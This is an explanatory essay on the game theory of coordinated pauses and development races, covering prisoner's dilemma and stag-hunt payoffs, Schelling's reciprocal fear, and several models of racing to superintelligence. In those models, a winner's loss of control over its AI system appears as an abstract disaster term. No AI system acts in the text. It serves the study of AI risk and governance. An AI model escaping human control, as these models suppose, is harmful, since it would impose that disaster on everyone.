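# First-mover advantage and the breaking of coordinated pauses, with the wartime atomic bomb programme as the main precedent

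## What a coordinated pause is and why a party may break it

A coordinated pause is an agreement, formal or informal, by which rival companies, laboratories or states stop a line of development for a stated time or until a condition is met. The nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons from 1958 to 1961, in the 1970s biologists held back some experiments that splice DNA from different organisms, and since 2023 researchers and politicians have argued over whether to pause development of the most capable artificial intelligence. The Allied atomic bomb programme of the Second World War is the main precedent for going ahead rather than pausing. Its scientists began work largely because they feared that Germany would have the bomb first.

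A party defects if it continues or resumes the forbidden work, openly or in secret. Suppose two chemical companies, Alder and Birch, are both developing a new fuel. The fuel may be unstable, and neither company has finished the tests that would show whether it is. They agree to stop all other work on it for a year while the tests run. If Alder keeps a production team working during that year, it defects.

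Alder might break the pause for the first-mover advantage, which is the extra amount a party gains by finishing before its rivals rather than with them or after them. Suppose the first company to sell the fuel earns 100 million, each earns 40 million if they start together, and a latecomer earns 10 million. The first-mover advantage is then 60 million over a tie and 90 million over second place. Whether that is enough for Alder to break the pause depends on what else it could lose, including what it would lose if the fuel exploded, and how likely that is.

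### Four outcomes and two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the example to four outcomes. Each company either pauses or breaks the pause, without knowing what the other has chosen. Four letters stand for what each outcome is worth to a company, with profits, accidents and lawsuits all counted in:

- R, the "reward", if both pause
- T, the "temptation", if it breaks the pause while the other keeps it
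- P, the "punishment", if both break the pause and race
- S, the "sucker's payoff", if it pauses alone while the other races

In the prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest of these, followed by R, P and S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Birch pauses | Birch breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
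| Alder breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 3 by pausing and 5 by breaking. If Birch breaks, Alder gets 0 by pausing and 1 by breaking, so Alder does better by breaking in either case. Birch can reason the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by pausing.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is stable here because a company that switches to pausing drops from 1 to 0. Either company can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking a mutual pause, so the pause is unstable. According to the entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out a game of this kind in 1950 to see whether real players would end up at the equilibrium. To be stable, a pause needs something outside the game to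 change these payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of many later dealings.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can desert the other and catch a hare. In this game R is the largest payoff. With R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 1 and 0, the table becomes:

| | Birch pauses | Birch breaks |
|---|---|---|
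| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder breaks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder now loses a point if it breaks a pause that Birch is keeping, perhaps because the fuel is dangerous enough to spoil a lone seller's profits. Both companies pausing is an equilibrium, but so is both racing, since a company that stops alone still falls from 1 to 0. Both would prefer that they pause, but they may still end up racing. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states are in this position too. No authority above them can make and enforce law, so a policy that would reward everyone if the others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not.

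A visible first step helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, if Alder stops first and Birch can see it, Birch's best reply is to stop as well, and Alder can count on that. In a prisoner's dilemma, Birch's best reply is still to race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who got help first would have no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

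### How sure of its rival a party has to be

In the stag hunt Alder's choice turns on how likely it thinks Birch is to keep the pause. Call that probability q. Alder's expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is:

- if it pauses: qR + (1 − q)S
- if it breaks: qT + (1 − q)P

Pausing is at least as good as breaking when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S). The difference R − T is what Alder would throw away by breaking faith with a Birch that kept it. The difference P − S is what Alder would lose by keeping faith with a Birch that did not. Solving for q gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which a party's own restraint pays:

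required confidence = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

For the stag hunt above, the required confidence is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If pausing alone is far worse, because the winner also takes the loser's existing customers, S might be −5. The required confidence then rises to 6 / (6 + 1), about 86%. Both companies still prefer the mutual pause to any other outcome, but if Alder thinks there is an 80% chance that Birch will keep it, Alder should break it.

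A bigger temptation changes the other difference, the one between R and T. With S back at 0 and T raised from 3 to 3.9, the required confidence is about 91%, and it reaches 100% when T equals R. Once T exceeds R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Alder would break the pause even if it were certain that Birch would keep it. Trust then makes matters slightly worse. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Alder's gain from breaking is 1 + q, which rises from 1 when Alder is sure that Birch will cheat to 2 when it is sure that Birch will not. A first-mover advantage can affect both differences at once, since the winner's gain raises T and whatever the winner takes from the loser lowers S.

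A party with no evidence about its rival might treat the rival's two choices as equally likely. By that rule it should race whenever T + P is greater than R + S, or equivalently, whenever the required confidence is above 50%. Game theorists then call racing the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. The required confidence is exactly 50% in the first stag hunt above and far higher in the one with S at −5.

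### Three motives

A party may break a pause because it wants the advantage of moving first, because it fears that a rival will take that advantage, or because it doubts that the danger is real.

The first two motives go back to Hobbes, who named competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory as the causes of quarrel. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models the first two, which it calls greed and fear. Two leaders each choose between attack and peace. If both choose peace, each gets 0. Attacking has a cost c, and the attacker gains µ if the other leader has chosen peace. A leader who chooses peace and is attacked loses d, which is larger than µ. The first-mover advantage, µ, measures greed, and d measures fear. A leader whose cost is below µ attacks whatever the rival does. A leader whose cost is between µ and d is in a stag hunt and wants to match the rival's choice. A leader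 whose cost is above d never attacks.

Fearful and greedy parties respond to the same news in opposite ways. In a second model, of arms inspections, Baliga and Sjöström have a strong state decide whether to attack a weaker one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. A fearful leader attacks if he knows the weaker state is armed, while a greedy one attacks if he knows it is not. For a pause, this suggests that proof of a rival's restraint will reassure a fearful party but show a greedy one that it has an opportunity to get ahead. Historians often cannot tell whether a party was fearful or greedy. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Russia's long-standing wish to control the Turkish Straits, which fits either motive.

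Doubt about the danger changes the payoffs a party believes it faces. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model of this for superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. If someone does, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of the system, which happens with probability p and leaves everyone with −D. A party that breaks the pause alone can therefore expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is less than 0, the value of the mutual pause, only when p is greater than W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Below the threshold the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a stag hunt.

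With the same payoffs, the confidence a party needs that its rival will pause is (1 − p)W / pD, where p is its estimate of the risk of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a party that puts the risk at 20% needs to be only 44% sure that its rival will pause. One that puts it at 12% needs to be 81% sure, and one that puts it at 5% will not pause however sure it is. Two rivals with the same preferences can therefore face different games because they disagree about the evidence of danger.

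All of this depends on how D compares with W, and a reader of the essay questioned whether D is so much larger. A winner who could turn the resources of the whole future to his own values might want victory as much as he fears disaster, and so might a leader who hoped the technology would save him from ageing and death. The essayist replied that few people in government take longer lives into account, though heads of AI companies may. If the gain from winning also exceeds the harm from losing, and the risk is very low, both sides can prefer a race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call that game Deadlock, and parties in it have no reason to agree to a pause in the first place.

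### Preemption and reciprocal fear

Fear can lead a party to break a pause even when neither side wants the prize enough to break it for that reason alone. Preemption is moving earlier than one otherwise would because a rival may move first. The classic study is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper about nuclear war by the economist Thomas Schelling, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). It opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows this: "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Schelling noted that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint funds face the same payoffs.

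Baliga and Sjöström find the pattern in July 1914, drawing on Henry Kissinger's history. Germany's war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising, so when Russia mobilised, Germany attacked France. Yet Russia had given assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany, and neither country had made a specific demand of the other that was worth a war.

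Schelling asked whether such suspicion reinforces itself when both sides calculate rationally. He gave peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack h, and being its victim −h. He then assumed that each side had a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and that both sides knew these chances. Peace is stable as long as each chance stays below 1 − h, so each side's confidence that the other will not attack in this way must be above h. If h is 0.5 and each side's chance is 20%, restraint is worth 0.64 to each and a deliberate attack 0.40, so both hold back. If each side's chance is 80%, restraint is worth 0.04 and a deliberate attack 0.10, so both attack.

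Schelling found that small fears do not add up to larger ones among players of this sort. Either the basic risk is enough by itself to make someone attack, or everyone can see that it is not, and fear of the other's fear adds nothing. A party can therefore gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. Schelling compared this to two wary partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, so that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

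Fear again builds on itself when it directly changes the likelihood of an attack. A nervous man with a gun is more likely to fire, and his visible nervousness makes the other man nervous in turn. Schelling noted that governments can behave the same way if they decide by vote and more members favour attack as the perceived threat rises. Warning systems have the same effect. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer real attacks raises more false alarms, so a side that grows more afraid accepts a higher risk of attacking by mistake, which gives its rival more to fear. A party watching for cheating during a pause faces the same trade-off when it decides how much evidence of a breach it needs before resuming work.

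Baliga and Sjöström show that fear of attack can snowball even among rational leaders when neither side knows how dangerous the other is. In their game, each leader knows his own cost of attacking but can only guess at his rival's. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival (µ) is 1, and the loss from being attacked while holding back (d) is 12. One leader in ten has a cost below 1 and attacks for the gain alone. The risk of facing one is enough to make every leader with a cost up to 2.1 attack out of fear. Now 21% attack, which draws in leaders with costs up to 3.3, and after five more rounds of this reasoning every leader attacks. If d is 8 instead, the spread stops when a third of leaders attack, because those with costs above 8 never will and the others can count on that. This model seems closer to most real pauses than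 Schelling's, since rivals seldom know each other's cost of attacking.

Talk can stop fear from spreading if greed is rare. Friendly messages are hard to trust, because even a leader bent on attack wants his rival to stay peaceful and so has every reason to sound peaceful himself. But leaders with middling costs care most about knowing what the rival will do, and in Baliga and Sjöström's solution they give up the chance to lull him and announce a hawkish line. Two leaders who both do so then keep the peace with each other. Once these middling leaders have set themselves apart, fear can no longer spread through them to the most peaceful leaders, who can then trust a friendly message, though they are occasionally betrayed. If µ is small enough, this brings the chance of peace as close to certainty as one likes. If µ is large, the solution fails, because a cautious leader should not believe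 any message from a rival who is likely to attack out of greed.

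## When a first-mover advantage is large enough to break a pause

A party that breaks a pause usually gives up safety, since most pauses are meant to leave time for tests. The first-mover advantage needed to justify that loss depends partly on how much speed the party gains by skipping precautions.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this exchange as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI, though they note that the model fits any technology with a large reward for finishing first. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and K, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

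A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can do so and still have some chance of building a working AI. To prevent that, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If enmity is 0.5, the second team is more willing to let the leader win, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided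 by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With K at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
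| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. A larger K makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. Disaster is also more likely when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to hurry, than a team that knows neither.

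Either of the two right-hand columns can show the higher risk. With K at 1, two teams and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both. When each team knows only its own capability and K is large, extra teams can also lower the risk slightly, because they make a weak team less likely to win.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no way to agree to stop. But the model still suggests what a broken pause would lead to, and why a pause would be hardest to keep among many bitter, closely matched rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries to reduce enmity and merging teams to reduce their number.

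### What rivals know about each other

In that model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is enough. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a quantity called decisiveness, m, which sets how reliably the better performer wins. A lead of 0.15 gives the leader a 68% chance of winning if m is 5, and 82% if m is 10. Decisiveness is likely to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

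More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then increases the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or sacrifice safety if they find they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with K at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and riskier when it is above.

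Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting. The United States rushed to catch up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 instead sped up a race by showing the Americans that a programme they had underestimated was slightly ahead of theirs. They hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

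A further result is that the overall risk rises if a losing state's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state's caution then partly protects its rival's prize as well as its own, so each spends less on safety.

Knowing whether a rival has paused its work is different from knowing how capable it is. Inspectors might build trust by confirming that work had stopped without revealing how far it had got, so that two nearly level rivals would not learn how close they were. Complete secrecy would not work, because it can make agreement harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

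### A threshold for the first-mover advantage

In *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Their paper, a preprint from May 2026 that has not had peer review, has two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Five quantities decide the outcome:

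- Δ, the capability gap, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost to both states if the winner loses control of its system. At C = 2 this is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. It plays the part of luck, and is the same as 1/m in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.
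- s is the winner's chance of keeping control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The paper's 15% figure for the risk from racing is an interpretation of expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of extinction itself are closer to 5%.

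Racing also gives a state a head start of 0.15 over a pausing rival, since each unit of safety given up in the model adds one unit of speed. With σ at 0.1, a state that breaks a pause against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and the chance of the rival that keeps pausing falls to 18%.

Roussel and colleagues then ask how large C must be before a state does better by pausing. The answer depends on what the rival does:

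- if the rival pauses: C ≥ WL(1 − exp(−b)) / (1 − s) − 1
- if the rival races: C ≥ sWL(exp(b) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For the frontrunner it is 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/σ)), and for the laggard it is 1 minus that. The letter b stands for (1 − s)/σ, the head start from racing divided by the uncertainty, and exp(b) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power b.

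Take two equal rivals, with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. Then L is 0.5 and b is 1.5. Pausing beside a pausing rival pays once C reaches 0.5 × 0.777 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6. Pausing beside a racing rival pays only once C reaches 0.85 × 0.5 × 3.48 / 0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt. The paper does not calculate the required confidence, but it follows from the payoffs. In this table each payoff is that of a state facing an equal rival:

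| C | Both pause | It breaks the pause alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | it races even if certain |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | it pauses regardless |

At C = 2, a state has to be very sure its rival will comply before it pauses, but at C = 4 it can reasonably pause even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

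Solving the same formulas for W shows how large the first-mover advantage has to be. Equal rivals with these values of s and σ break a mutual pause once W exceeds about 0.39 × (1 + C). If C is 1, so that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the limit is 0.77, which means the pause fails if the loser can expect less than about a quarter of what the winner gets. If W is below 0.20, both states pause whatever each expects the other to do.

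A smaller prize therefore makes a pause easier to keep. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for C from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. Raising σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 gives thresholds of about 0.8 and 2.2.

Some of these results depend heavily on the 15% risk from racing. If that risk were 5% and the head start correspondingly smaller, equal rivals would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, to keep a mutual pause at σ = 0.1. The model also favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the risk. But it hardly describes a pause, because someone still wins when both states "pause", so they are really choosing between slow, perfectly safe development and fast, risky development. For the same reason, σ cannot capture the chance that superintelligence is impossible, although Roussel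 and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether it is possible.

### When one rival is ahead

A gap between the rivals gives them different reasons to break a pause. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and gains little from extra speed. The laggard is likely to lose unless it takes a risk. Roussel and colleagues divide the possible cases into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

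- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In Trust, which is the stag hunt, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the formulas place these worlds at the following values of C:

| Gap Δ | Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
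|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The middle row shows that a modest gap can make a pause harder to keep. At C = 2, equal rivals could keep a pause if they trusted each other. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner would pause. The frontrunner would otherwise be willing to pause, but knowing this, it would race too. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner is safe enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

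*Racing to the Precipice* is more reassuring about wide gaps. In its model, a leader far enough ahead can take full safety precautions, and the second team lets it win. But that model assumes that every team can adjust its safety in small steps and that the highest score always wins. If a reckless team that is behind can win by luck, the leader's caution no longer guarantees a safe result. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Stafford and others, in whose model wide gaps increase risk when enmity is high and reduce it when enmity is low.

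Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to shrink the range in which a pause is stable, and uncertainty about who is ahead to widen it. They also assume that both sides know C, although real rivals may disagree about the danger.

### When one racer endangers everyone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy institute RAND, reaches a less hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. Two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than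 one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c.

Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline is worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24, so a mutual agreement to hold back can last only if c is above 24. The required confidence, which the RAND researchers do not calculate, is the gain divided by c. It is 80% if c is 30 and 50% if c is 48.

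But however large c becomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because they assign the risk differently. In their model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is, so a state that pauses alone still prevents a disaster if it wins. In the RAND model, a single accelerating country imposes the whole cost on both, whoever finishes first, so the other country's restraint adds no safety and only lowers its own chance of winning. The RAND model therefore has no Safe Harmony, and a pause always depends on trust.

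Which assumption is better depends on the source of the danger. If the harm comes from the finished system, the risk depends on the winner's caution. If it can also come from experiments along the way, or from a war that the race provokes, one racer may be enough to endanger everyone. Even then, the RAND assumption seems too strong, since two reckless programmes are probably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

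They conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until governments can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This does not follow from the model alone, because they do not estimate A, B or c. They point instead to signs of competition, such as the White House's AI plan of July 2025, which emphasises American leadership. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still think winning matters more.

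Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that breaks the agreement then gets a head start of only one round, which is worth little if AGI is unlikely to arrive in that round. Take the example above with c at 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and assume that each round's ordinary profits are the same at either pace. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, breaking the agreement is worth 60 − 10 + 2.4, or 52.4, so the countries hold back. If the chance is 50%, breaking it is worth 62, so they accelerate. The agreement fails once the chance exceeds c divided by the gain from accelerating, here 10/24, or about 42%.

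A pause may therefore be easier to keep when the finish is far away than when it is near. That conclusion also assumes that each country would notice a breach within a round, since a longer secret head start is worth more. If both know in advance which round will be the last, the agreement fails, because neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

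### Whether the advantage is decisive

All these results take the size of the prize as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. People who favour racing often assume that it would.

They mainly argue that a decisive advantage may require a large lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a system at step 30 might overwhelm a country at step 15 but not one at step 29. Turning better software into military power also takes time, since armies still need large numbers of weapons and progress in robotics has been slow.

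A large lead may also be hard to keep. Followers can learn cheaply from the leader's system by training their own on its answers, and they may be able to steal it outright. Experts in 2025 generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that feared subjection might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

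AI could begin to improve itself, quickly turning a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but they argue that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They do not claim that their arguments rule out a decisive lead.

If they are right, W is smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and a pause is easier to keep. But theft and copying also bring the rivals closer together, and teams cut the most corners in close races. An imagined advantage can also break a pause, because a government that wrongly believes it can dominate the world will act on that belief.

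In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, doubts about the prize are not enough by themselves to make keeping a pause better than breaking it. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which breaking a pause alone is worth 4, a mutual pause 3, a mutual race 2 and pausing alone 0. The added dangers of racing lower the mutual race to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage then lower the value of breaking a pause from 4 to 3, which makes it as good as keeping it. They get a stag hunt only by raising the mutual pause from 3 to 5, because they argue that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but this last step assumes that cooperation can work, which is much of what advocates of racing deny.

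Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

### Whether the laggard should pause first

The laggard has the most to gain from breaking a pause, so it is unlikely to start one. But a laggard that is almost sure to lose may do best by stopping first, if the frontrunner can see it stop. It gives up a small chance of winning, and the frontrunner may then proceed more carefully.

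Roussel and colleagues have both states choose at once, so they do not consider what happens if one stops first, but their payoffs can be used to test it. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 1, with the other values as before. If the states choose at once, both race, and the laggard can expect about −0.05. If the laggard stops first, the frontrunner does better by pausing (0.88) than by racing on (0.68). The laggard can then expect 0.12, so it does better by stopping first. This does not hold for equal rivals at the same C, because the second state would respond to the first one's pause by racing.

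Once the frontrunner has paused, however, the laggard could raise its own payoff from 0.12 to 0.26 by starting again. The frontrunner therefore needs either a binding commitment from the laggard, such as giving up the computer chips it would need, or enough warning of a restart to resume in time. Such a commitment works like Schelling's padlock, with the weaker partner locking first.

A laggard's pause also has an advantage over a frontrunner's, because it widens the gap and so the frontrunner can be more cautious, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A frontrunner that pauses alone loses some of its lead, which leaves it less time to spare for safety later.

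A laggard has less reason to stop if second place is worth having, as it would be for a country that could defend itself with a slightly inferior system. The case for stopping fails if the laggard thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, because it then gains nothing from making that victory safer. The frontrunner also has to believe that the extra time will reduce the danger, and a few months may not be enough to solve a hard technical problem. Sudden jumps in capability would make it hard for the frontrunner to know how long it could safely wait. If there are several laggards, every one that is close enough to catch up has to stop.

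## Why the chance of completing a pause can collapse

A pause among several rivals may depend on every rival keeping it. Even if each is very likely to keep it, the chance that all will can be low.

### How small risks multiply

Suppose each of n parties has the same chance, h, of breaking the pause in any month, whatever the others do and however long the pause has lasted. Each party then keeps the pause for a month with probability 1 − h, and all of them keep it for t months with the completion probability:

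(1 − h)^(nt)

For a pause of 12 months, the formula gives these chances of completion:

| Monthly chance of defection (h) | Two parties | Five parties | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 1% | 79% | 55% | 30% |
| 3% | 48% | 16% | 3% |

These values of h, like all those that follow, are illustrations and not measurements.

Doubling the number of parties lowers the chance of completing a pause as much as doubling its length does, so ten parties are as likely to complete six months as five are to complete twelve. For five parties to have a 90% chance of completing a year, h has to be below about 0.18%, which means that each party must have about a 98% chance of lasting the year.

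One unreliable party can do more harm to a pause than all the others combined. If four parties each have a 0.5% monthly risk of breaking the pause, they have a 79% chance of completing a year. Adding a fifth party with a 10% monthly risk reduces that chance to 22%. The four might do better without the fifth, but only if they could tolerate it racing while they paused.

A party with good intentions may also break a pause because it misjudges the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can act alone, for example by publishing dangerous research, and each estimates the value of acting with some random error. If acting is harmful and each of N members independently has a chance p of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one will act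 is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic member's estimate, so the group acts too often even if its members underestimate the value of acting as often as they overestimate it.

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that someone acts is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

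Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A developer that sincerely thinks a pause has served its purpose is in a similar position to the magazine's staff. The same reasoning applies when a pause needs everyone's consent and one government can block it by refusing to join.

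Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member be more cautious about acting alone. A member's decision to act matters only if nobody else would act, which means all the others have judged the action less favourably. In one of their examples, the best rule for a group of four is to act only if the estimated value is above 1, rather than above 0. When the true value is −1, this rule reduces the chance of a harmful action from 50% to 9%. A majority vote also works well if everyone obeys it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that such caution might have stopped some useful dissenters, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. The problem is also smaller if members tend to make the same errors, as when rival companies rely on the same safety tests.

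### How one breach leads to others

So far, we have assumed that each party decides independently. In practice, if one party resumes work, the others have more reason to resume. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this kind of dependence with a crowd that may riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before he will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one broken window, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

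Now suppose that ten developers have thresholds for breaking a pause of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The pause holds because none of them will go first. Then one of the developers with a threshold of 1 becomes a little more impatient, and its threshold falls to 0. It resumes work, the other developer with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all ten are racing, even though the average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

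Inferring the parties' motives from the outcome is therefore risky, as Granovetter warns. All ten developers end up racing, but nine of them would have kept the pause if the first had. A pause that holds may also include several parties that would leave as soon as one other party did.

The change from calm to riot can be sudden. Granovetter gives 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25. As he increases the standard deviation, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2.

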